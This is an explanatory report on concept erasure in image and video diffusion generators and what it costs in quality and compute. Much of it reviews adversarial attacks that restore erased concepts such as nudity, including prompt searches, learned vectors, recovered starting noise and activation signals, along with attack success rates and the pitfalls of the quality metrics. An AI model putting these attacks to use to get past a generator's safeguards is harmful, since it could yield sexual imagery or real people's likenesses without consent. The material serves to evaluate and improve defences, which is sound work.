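# What robust safety training costs image and video generators in quality and compute

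## How image and video generators work and where safeguards can act

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Developers train them on enormous collections of captioned material from the internet, and the trained systems can produce pornography, violence, the likenesses of real people and close imitations of living artists. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained generator so that it stops producing one chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular painter's style. The change takes computing time and may make the generator worse at ordinary prompts, and a technique designed for one kind of network may not work on another. How serious these drawbacks are depends a good deal on which part of the generator the technique alters.

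### Denoising in a compressed space

Most current generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real picture, add random noise to it, and have a network (the denoiser) predict the noise. Write $x_t$ for the picture at noise level $t$, $c$ for the prompt, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $\theta$ for the network's weights. Training then minimises the average squared gap between true and predicted noise:

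$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. In each round, the denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampling program removes a portion of it and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the denoiser. After tens of rounds, this produces a new picture.

All that repetition takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a strong model of the time needed about five days to produce 50,000 samples on a single A100 graphics processor. The paper reduces this computation by running the denoiser on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that developers train once and then leave unchanged, compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand that grid back into an image.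 The space of such grids is called the latent space, and the denoiser works only there. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each into a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four values each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, a factor of 48. Nearly all large image and video generators now work this way, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

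A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion has three working parts: a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder that expands the finished latent into pixels. Developers often use an existing text encoder and freeze it while they train the denoiser, so it is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the model. An erasure method can alter the text encoder or the denoiser, and the two choices affect quality and compute differently.

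In Stable Diffusion's early versions the denoiser is a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that passes the latent through coarser and coarser grids and then back up to full size. Text reaches it through cross-attention layers. At each of these layers every position in the picture produces a query, and every vector from the text encoder produces a key and a value. Where a query matches a key well, more of that word's value flows into that position:

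$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vectors. Information flows only from the text to the picture, through a small, identifiable set of weights. Many early erasure methods relied on this structure.

### Guidance

A denoiser that simply receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual correction comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who trained a single network to make predictions both with and without a prompt. During training they replaced the condition at random, with some fixed probability, by an empty placeholder. At generation time the network then runs twice at each step, and the sampler combines the two results:

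$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)]$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies it. If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the difference is 0.3. With $\alpha = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Stronger guidance produces pictures that match the prompt better but vary less. The core of the standard erasure method is the same bracketed term with its sign reversed.

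### Transformers and video

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small square patches, treats each patch as a token, and lets every token attend to every other. With patches of two by two cells, the 32 by 32 latent above becomes 256 tokens. They tried several ways of feeding in the condition, including cross-attention, which added roughly 15% to the computation. Using the condition to rescale the activations inside each block worked best. Their conditions were class labels, such as a breed of dog, but a full sentence needs a method that can pass more information to the model.

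Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, built a two-way channel between text and image for Stable Diffusion 3 by putting the text and image tokens into one sequence and running a single attention operation over all of them. Text and image keep separate weights, but each can influence the other in every block. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this multimodal diffusion transformer as the design that modern generators adopt. Anyone who wants to erase a concept from such a model has no separate text-to-picture pathway to edit, because the prompt acts on the picture inside layers that also handle everything else.

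Current video models denoise all the frames of a clip jointly, because frames generated one by one would not fit together. *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) describes an open video model whose autoencoder compresses clips by a factor of four in time and eight in each spatial direction. Flicker, measured as the average difference between neighbouring frames in reconstructed clips, fell from 93.2 with an image autoencoder to 86.3 with the version chosen for the model. To save computation, earlier video models attended within each frame and then, separately, along time at each position. If a head moved between two frames, the patches showing it in one frame could not attend directly to those showing it in the other. In CogVideoX, every patch of every frame can attend to every other patch and to the text.

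*Wan* (2025) describes Alibaba's open video model of the same name, which uses the same compression factors and then groups cells into patches of two by two. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes a sequence of 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens, compared with 256 for the small image above. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and sampling typically takes around 50 steps.

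CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo have dropped cross-attention, but Wan, also a diffusion transformer, has kept it. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes recent video models as having dropped it, but its experiments cover only the first two families. Whether an erasure method fits a video model therefore depends on the particular model.

Many newer generators, for images as well as video, also predict something other than the noise. In Wan's training the noisy latent lies on a straight line between pure noise $x_0$ and the clean latent $x_1$:

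$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

The network predicts the velocity $v$, the direction and distance from noise to data. Some models, including Stable Diffusion 3, define it with the opposite sign. If the noise value is −0.4 and the clean value is 0.8, the velocity is 1.2. Halfway along, the latent is 0.2, and adding half the velocity, 0.6, gives the clean value of 0.8. A velocity prediction holds the same information as a noise prediction because, given $x_t$ and $t$, either can be calculated from the other. CogVideoX uses a related definition with a curved noise schedule.

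### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard can act on the prompt, inside the model, or on the output. Prompt filters classify the request, or its encoded form, before generation begins. Output filters inspect the finished image. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes the one that came with Stable Diffusion, which replaces a flagged image with a black one. Prompt and output filters are still the most common defences in deployed systems, according to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026). Both are wrapper defences, meaning they leave the generator unchanged.

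Prompt filters and output filters both have weaknesses even when they stay switched on. In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that indirect phrasing gets past prompt filters, and that output filters waste compute because they reject a video only after it has been fully generated. The wasted compute seems minor for a single image but more significant for a clip of 75,600 tokens.

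Inside the model, developers can either change the weights or leave them alone and steer the computation while it runs. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early example of steering, adds a term to the guidance formula that pushes each step away from unsafe content. Papers disagree on how to classify such methods. *SafeGuider* counts Safe Latent Diffusion as an internal defence because it interferes with the generation process. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) groups it with filters, outside the model, because the weights are unchanged and a user can run the ordinary sampler without the extra term. The second classification is more useful for determining who can remove a safeguard.

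Where a safeguard acts matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but its code and weights were also public, and *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) noted how easily users could disable the filter. *OPSD-Erase* (November 2026) makes the same point about every defence outside the weights. Kundu and colleagues observe that most open video models have no built-in safeguard at all. Users of a closed model can reach it only through the provider's interface, and they can't remove the filters because these run on the provider's machines. Changing the weights would add a second layer of protection to a closed model, but in an open-weight model it may be the only protection that users can't easily remove after downloading it.

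An older way to make an image generator safe was to remove objectionable pictures from the training data and retrain from scratch. Stability AI did this for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues put the compute required at 150,000 GPU-hours and reported user complaints that image quality had suffered. They also tested the model on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of requests likely to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of a little under half. These results made it attractive to edit finished weights instead, which takes little compute.

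### The basic erasure objective

Gandikota and colleagues called their edit Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. They began by writing down the distribution they wanted. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)$ the probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$. The edited model should satisfy

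$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

so that a picture becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. The number $\eta$ (eta) sets how severe the penalty is.

A denoiser does not handle probabilities directly, so the formula needs translating. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\,|\,x) = P(x\,|\,c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x$. The term $P(c)$ does not depend on the picture and drops out, which leaves

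$$(1+\eta)\,\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x\,|\,c)$$

At any given noise level, a denoiser's noise prediction is approximately such a gradient multiplied by a fixed negative factor. The factor is the same for both terms, so one can put noise predictions in place of the gradients. Write $\epsilon^*_c$ for the original model's prediction with the prompt $c$ and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ for its prediction without a prompt. Regrouped, the target for the edited model is

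$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,[\epsilon^*_c - \epsilon^*_\varnothing]$$

When given concept $c$, the edited model should predict what the original predicts without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the difference that $c$ makes to the original's prediction. The bracketed term is the same as in the guidance formula, but it is subtracted instead of added.

With the earlier numbers, the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. For $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, and for $\eta = 3$ it would be −0.7. The edited model starts as a copy of the original, so with $\eta = 1$ it first outputs 0.5, a squared error of 0.36, and training pulls the output down towards −0.1. Guidance then amplifies the edit at generation time, so the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept about as strongly as it used to pull the picture towards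 it. If the edited model reaches −0.1 and its prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, where the original model gave 2.45.

Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one being trained. At each step, the copy being trained generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes its two predictions on that image, the program combines them into a target, and one update moves the trained copy's prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 of these updates, each on a single example, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data.

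Erasing a concept also requires choosing which weights to update. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. When used to erase Van Gogh, it removed his style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles largely alone. ESD-u changes everything else in the U-Net. Those layers help to draw a car whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt, so editing them removes a concept more globally. This suits nudity, since many prompts that lead to it never mention it. But ESD-u also removed Van Gogh's traits from pictures in other artists' styles.

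On the I2P prompts, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, far below the 417 of the retrained model. The same paper has an early measurement of what such an edit costs. The researchers erased nudity at three strengths and checked how well a classifier could still recognise ten unrelated kinds of object in the edited model's pictures:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on unrelated objects |
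|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last nine percentage points of erasure reduced accuracy on objects such as parachutes and petrol pumps by 27 points. These results cover one concept on one model, and the evaluation used only ordinary prompts.

The ESD objective carries over to models that predict velocity. For a fixed noisy latent and noise level, the velocity is the noise prediction rescaled and shifted by a constant. The ESD target is a weighted sum of two predictions, and the weights, $1+\eta$ and $-\eta$, add up to one, so the sum keeps the same shift. Ye and colleagues use the same formula with $v$ in place of $\epsilon$ for both of their video families, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for image generators that predict velocity. Researchers still use ESD as a baseline, for instance in *FlowErase-RL* (2026).

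The choice of weights carries over less well to Stable Diffusion 3, which lacks the kind of cross-attention layers that ESD-x requires. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) tried ESD on that model and could not get effective erasure. The paper was trying to erase offensive words written inside images, an unusual target that may have contributed to the failure along with the architecture.

### Adversarial prompts

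Adversarial prompts, which are inputs built to make an erased model produce the erased concept, often succeed. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports their attack success rate, the share of attempts after which a detector finds the concept in the output. The rate was 100% against the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 73.24% against the ESD model with nudity erased. ESD did better on other concepts, with rates of 60% for churches and 36% for the style of Van Gogh. Gandikota and colleagues therefore overstated the security of their method, ESD, when they wrote that, because the concept was gone from the weights, erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

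The nudity-erased model resisted about one attack in four, and it had become slightly worse at generating ordinary pictures. Its FID, which measures the distance between the feature distributions of two sets of images, had risen from 16.7 to 18.18, where lower is closer.

The derivation starts from a distribution over all pictures, with the concept divided out, but the training target fixes the model's prediction only when the prompt is $c$. Other inputs can lead to the same picture, and the objective does not directly constrain them. Even a harmless prompt can bring the concept back. Ye and colleagues found that a video model trained in this way to forget "beagle dog" still produced accurate beagles when the prompt had the dog running on a grassy lawn. An attacker who searches deliberately has far more inputs to choose from, so Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training, in which each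 update trains the model against inputs optimised to defeat its current version.

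## What an attack success rate near zero does and does not show

Zhang and colleagues called the result of this training AdvUnlearn. With nudity erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.13%, compared with 73.24% for ESD. Two later papers tested AdvUnlearn on the same concept and generator. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reported an ASR of 16.94%, and *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 1.38%. All three figures can be right because an ASR depends on both the model and the test.

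### Calculating the rate

Each attempt involves an adversarial input, a generated picture and a detector that scores the picture. For $N$ attempts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[D(G_\theta(a_i, s_i)) > \tau\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the adversarial input, $s_i$ is the random seed that fixes the starting noise, $G_\theta$ is the erased generator with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the detector's score for the concept. Each term in the sum is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. If the detector flags 30 pictures in 142 attempts, the ASR is 21.13%.

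Of these quantities, the defence determines only $\theta$. The tester chooses the inputs, seeds, detector and threshold, and each choice can change the result substantially.

The inputs usually matter most, and they depend on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the weights and can optimise every $a_i$ against the model being tested. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't have the weights and relies on clever wording or prompts that worked against other models.

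Researchers often use four test suites. UnlearnDiffAtk uses a model's weights to search for prompts that defeat that model. Ring-A-Bell generates adversarial prompts without access to the model under test. P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, automatically searches for prompts that get past concept removal. MMA-Diffusion supplies a large collection of adversarial prompts, of which Kusumba's team used 1,000.

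An attack's name doesn't fully determine the test. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes P4D as a white-box attack, but Farashah and colleagues used a ready-made set of P4D prompts as a black-box test. They also ran Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion in black-box and white-box versions.

### Seven tests of one model

The three papers together contain seven kinds of attack on AdvUnlearn with nudity erased:

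| Test | Zhang and colleagues | Kusumba and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE (learned vectors in place of words) | 39.44% | – | – |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13% | 16.94% | – |
| PH2P (prompt search) | 5.63% | – | – |
| PEZ (prompt search) | 3.52% | – | – |
| MMA-Diffusion | – | 0.00% | 2.10% |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | 1.20% | 0.93% |
| P4D | – | – | 1.10% |

The 1.38% average covers the last three rows, which are all black-box tests. Their prompts were not tailored to AdvUnlearn, and most fail against it. UnlearnDiffAtk searches afresh for weak points in each model and finds some that a fixed list misses. CCE, which uses learned vectors instead of words, has the highest success rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the larger space of possible inputs.

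For this model, the fixed lists were barely harder than ordinary requests. Kusumba and colleagues also ran 142 prompts from the I2P benchmark without any attack, and AdvUnlearn failed on 1.40% of them. ESD's failure rates were higher but also similar across these tests, at 13.30% on I2P, 13.92% on Ring-A-Bell and 11.00% on MMA-Diffusion, then rose to 78.81% under UnlearnDiffAtk. A paper that reported only the black-box figures would make ESD look fairly safe.

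The gap between 21.13% and 16.94% could easily be chance, since it amounts to about six pictures across the 142 prompts that Kusumba's team report for this attack. Their test was not simply weaker, because their rate for ESD was higher than Zhang's 73.24%.

The two teams disagree about how independent UnlearnDiffAtk is of AdvUnlearn's training. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an unseen attack because they trained against inputs optimised for a different objective. Kusumba and colleagues attribute part of AdvUnlearn's low attack success rate to training on the kind of attack the test uses. If they are right, even the white-box figure somewhat overstates AdvUnlearn's robustness.

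From here on, "near zero" means an ASR below 5% on a named test. For nudity, the ASR against AdvUnlearn is near zero on PEZ and the three black-box suites, but not under UnlearnDiffAtk. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the ASR was lower for other concepts, at 2% for Van Gogh's style, 4% for tench (a fish), 6% for churches and 14% for parachutes. CCE succeeded 24% to 48% of the time on all of these.

A success rate this low also needs to be measured over enough attempts. Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts for each erased object. An attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty, so a score of 0 out of 50 can't quite establish that the rate is below 5%. For 0 out of 1,000, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Even that limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and an attacker can use different ones.

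### Seeds and detectors

Most benchmarks generate one picture per prompt from a fixed seed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this misses. They ran each erased model, without any attack, on 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, first with the benchmark's own seed and then with 20 random seeds per prompt. The random seeds gave 4,000 pictures per model.

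ESD's overall failure rate was similar with the fixed seed (28 of 200 pictures, or 14%) and the random seeds (510 of 4,000, or 12.75%). A single seed therefore gave a reasonable estimate of the average but did not reliably show whether a particular prompt was safe. For prompts that ESD had passed on the fixed seed, 7% of the pictures from other seeds contained nudity. The figure for three other methods was 4% (ACE), 12% (Receler) and 25% (EAP).

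The paper's headline figure of "up to 55%" comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, so the figure is weak evidence about models that seemed safe.

Still, a 7% failure rate is high when a user can retry a prompt. If each image had an independent 7% chance of failure, 20 tries would produce at least one failure 77% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since failures tend to cluster on certain prompts, but it is well above what a single-seed test suggests.

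Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the random starting noise that erasure methods use in training. Many draws don't produce the concept at all, so training on them does little to erase it. They propose drawing 20 starting noises, scoring the resulting pictures with a classifier, and training on the four that show the concept most clearly. This cut ESD's failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 pictures. It also lowered the ASR under Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, which suggests that some of the apparent weakness against adversarial prompts comes from incomplete training on ordinary ones.

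The detector can matter as much as the attack. NudeNet, the usual choice for nudity, looks for exposed body parts. Farashah and colleagues used it on pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, and found that many of the flagged pictures showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They then scored the same pictures with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image is safe:

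| Pictures from FLUX.1-dev | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, unedited model | 67.90% | 11.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion, after erasure | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| P4D, unedited model | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| P4D, after erasure | 13.22% | 0.83% |
| Ring-A-Bell, unedited model | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| Ring-A-Bell, after erasure | 48.10% | 16.46% |

On two of the three suites, the erased model's attack success rate is near zero when measured with LlavaGuard and well above 10% when measured with NudeNet. The erasure method's developers wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the more lenient detector, though they kept NudeNet for their main results. Neither detector is a definitive test of what counts as nudity, so human ratings are a useful check. Komaei Koma and colleagues had people rate 20,000 pictures from their experiments, and the ratings closely matched the results from their automatic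 detector, Open-NSFW2.

Figures from two papers may not be comparable, even on a test with the same name, because their set-ups can differ. On MMA-Diffusion, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 55.2% in Kusumba's tests and 93.20% in Farashah's. Kusumba's team set NudeNet's threshold at 0.6 and Farashah's team set it at 0.45. The lower threshold flags more pictures, which probably explains part of the gap. On Ring-A-Bell both teams used 0.6, but the unedited model still scored 59.49% in one paper and 98.13% in the other. The teams may well have used different selections of prompts. An ASR is therefore most informative alongside the unedited model's rate on the same test.

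### A grey image for every prompt

A generator that returns the same grey image for every prompt would have an attack success rate (ASR) of exactly zero on every test suite, for every seed and at any sensible detector threshold. Even an attacker with full access to its inputs and gradients couldn't change that, but the model would be useless. A low ASR alone can't distinguish this model from a successful defence, so it has to be read alongside a measure of how well the model still handles ordinary prompts.

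Some models reach a low ASR but produce much worse images. When Zhang and colleagues applied the plain ESD objective to the text encoder instead of the denoiser, the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk fell to 3.52%, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. But image quality worsened sharply, with FID rising from 16.70 to 59.10. In their test on churches, AdvUnlearn and an earlier method called ScissorHands both had an ASR of 6%, but FID was 18.06 for AdvUnlearn and 68.02 for ScissorHands.

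The problem can also be limited to prompts about the erased concept, in which case an average over ordinary prompts would miss it. Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities and measured success by whether a face-recognition program still identified them, so a picture without a face counted as a success. When they erased one celebrity with AdvUnlearn, only 70.8% of the pictures requested under that name contained a detectable face. For ESD the share was between 66.0% and 73.6%, depending on how many people they erased, and for their own method it was at least 96.8%. Part of the apparent success of AdvUnlearn and ESD therefore came from pictures without a detectable face.

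### Blocked or removed

When a model makes good pictures and has a low ASR, a concept may be "erased" in any of three senses. It may be blocked for the tested prompts, meaning that the model didn't produce it when tested. It may be blocked for all prompts, including those nobody has tried. Or it may be removed, so that the weights no longer contain what the model would need to draw it.

An attack success rate is direct evidence only about the tested prompts. Researchers can't try every prompt, so any claim about all of them is an extrapolation, though it is better supported if the attacks were white-box and varied. Even blocking every prompt would not mean the concept had been removed from the model. AdvUnlearn and TEA change only the text encoder, so the denoiser still has whatever it learned about nudity.

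Blocking all attack prompts would be enough for a closed system, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also give it other kinds of input, interfere with its computation or train it further. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who retrain the model to bring back the erased concept.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried to distinguish blocking a concept from removing it. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested each resulting model in several unrelated ways. Besides prompts, they used learned vectors in place of words, and they had the model finish pictures that the original model had begun. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and then the classifier's accuracy on unrelated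 concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vectors | Finishing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

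UCE rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, and RECE repeats such edits to catch inputs that still produce the erased concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model further. Training with gradient ascent directly lowers the model's likelihood of producing pictures of the concept.

All five methods score near zero on ordinary prompts. RECE also looks fairly strong under UnlearnDiffAtk, at 7.2%, but learned vectors recover the concept in 58.2% of its pictures. STEREO is near zero under UnlearnDiffAtk too, but when given half-started pictures, it completes one in five with the concept in them. The ranking of the methods also changes with the test, so no single attack can replace the others.

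A simple attack can succeed where an optimised one fails. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise during generation and kept the best of several results. This brought the concept back in 27.7% of pictures from ESD-u, more than UnlearnDiffAtk did. Keeping the best of several results raises the noise test's success rate, but an attacker can do the same.

Lu's team think the pattern reflects two mechanisms. Methods such as UCE and ESD mostly steer the model away from a concept it could still draw, while gradient ascent and STEREO come closer to destroying the ability. The methods that resist more tests also do more damage. Their accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 52%, compared with 70% or more for the others. This is only a correlation across a few methods, but it fits the idea that deeper erasure does more harm to unrelated concepts.

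The results in *M-ErasureBench* are worse for the defences. Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. Their detector found the concept in the following shares of pictures:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
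| Learned vectors, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned vectors, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise recovered from a picture, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training clearly helped against adversarial prompts, where its rate didn't rise. It helped much less against learned vectors fitted to the erased model, and not at all against starting noise recovered from a picture of the concept. The high rates on the last test are less alarming than they look, because an attacker who uses it already has such a picture. This weakness matters more for image editing, where a user starts from a picture and wants a variation on it. Weng's team also built an add-on that disrupts the concept during generation, but it reduced the rates in the last row only to between 35% and 55%.

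Their rates for ordinary prompts are far higher than those Lu's team found, although both teams tested ESD and UCE on the same generator. The teams used different concepts and different detectors, so it's hard to say which explains the gap.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, an audit from autumn 2026, Shi, Wei and colleagues added a fixed signal to the erased model's internal activations without changing the prompts or weights. They derived the signal from the original model's response to the concept. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of test pictures across five erasure methods, compared with 0% to 6% for matched random signals. Bicycles returned in at least 81% of pictures for every method. Among artistic styles, Monet's never returned, Van Gogh's returned in at most 15% of pictures, and Seurat's returned in 55% to 94%.

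These results show that an erased model can still respond to a concept it no longer draws on request. They don't prove that the concept remained intact in the weights, because the added signal carries information from the original model and, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, may have supplied some of the missing content. Shi and colleagues also call the comparison exploratory, and for each combination of concept and method they report the better result from two ways of choosing where to add the signal. Some of the pictures the detector counted showed only the concept's texture or a few of its parts. The failure to bring back Monet doesn't prove removal either, since a different signal might have worked.

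Erasure can add information to the weights. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared edited image and video models with their public originals and identified which concepts the developers had erased, without being told what to look for. A developer who erases the likenesses of a few people to protect their privacy could reveal who they are, however low the model's ASR.

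## How output quality on clean inputs is measured

Erasure papers use the word "quality" for at least four different things when they test a model on clean inputs. Clean inputs are ordinary prompts that do not ask for the erased concept. Suppose a developer erases horses from a generator and then asks it for a donkey in a field. Quality can mean that the picture looks realistic, that it matches the prompt, or that the model has not lost donkeys along with horses. It can also mean that the picture is close to the one the original model would have drawn from the same starting noise, which may not be true even of a good picture of a donkey.

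Some metrics measure how closely a safety-trained model's outputs match the original model's. If the prompt asks for a donkey and the two models draw different but equally good ones, these metrics still count the difference as damage. Other metrics measure realism, and they give a top score to a sharp, well-lit picture of a cow even though the prompt asked for a donkey. Two papers that use different metrics can therefore disagree about how much a method reduces quality without either having made a mistake.

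### FID and its blind spot

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images and gives no score to any single picture. An image-recognition network called Inception converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. For each collection one then calculates the mean of the features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. With $r$ for the reference collection and $g$ for the generated one,

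$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\right)$$

Researchers usually take prompts from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with captions. *FlowErase-OPD*, for instance, generates 10,000 or 30,000 images from COCO captions and compares them with real COCO photographs.

If the features were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations:

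$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

If the variance is 1 and an edit shifts every image by 1, the means differ by 1, the spread stays the same and the FID is 1. If the edit shifts only 1% of the images by 1, the mean moves by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the FID when squared. The spread also grows slightly, which adds about 0.00002, for a total of about 0.00012. The edit affects a hundredth as many images, but the FID is about 8,000 times smaller.

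A model could lose the ability to generate donkeys with almost no effect on its FID, since few COCO captions mention one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) objects more generally that most things in COCO are only weakly related to the erased concept, so scores based on it mainly reflect whether the model is still usable overall. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains that some papers report no FID for objects and styles because FID on general prompts hardly varies with the concept erased. Leaving it out may be a sensible way to save computing time, but the lack of variation also means that FID can't show which concepts were harder to erase cleanly.

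The number of images matters too, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance. In the same paper, the unedited generator had an FID of 115.27 on 480 images and 21.32 on 10,000. Erasing nudity with the paper's own method appeared to improve the generator on the small set, lowering the FID to 108.99, but did slight harm on the large set, raising it to 21.70. The method beat a rival at both sample sizes, as the paper notes, but the small sample was misleading about whether the edit had made the model worse.

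### Why FID values from different papers do not match

FID measures realism when the reference collection consists of real photographs. If the collection instead consists of the original model's own pictures, FID measures closeness to that model, and a low value doesn't indicate whether either model is good.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) tested many of the same methods as earlier papers. The table shows FID after nudity erasure in three sets of tests, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and COCO captions.

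| Tests by | Images | Reference collection | Unedited model | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn's developers | 10,000 | Real photographs | 16.70 | 18.18 | 19.34 |
| Saha and colleagues | 5,000 | Unedited model's images, according to the paper | 14.23 | 14.95 | 15.82 |
| Farashah and colleagues | 5,000 | Not stated | Left blank | 11.96 | 14.37 |

AdvUnlearn's developers found that it makes Stable Diffusion's images less realistic, although comparing the 14.37 in the bottom row with the 16.70 in the top row would lead a reader to conclude the opposite.

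Farashah and colleagues do not name their reference collection in the main text or the appendices, but their scores suggest that they used the original model's pictures. SPM, a method that changed the model so little that 82.84% of attacks still succeeded, scored 5.52. If the reference were real photographs, the lightly edited model would be about three times as close to them as the unedited model was in the AdvUnlearn tests, even though the smaller sample should have pushed the score up. If the reference were the original model's pictures, a light edit should score low. The original model would score zero against itself, which would explain why its score is blank.

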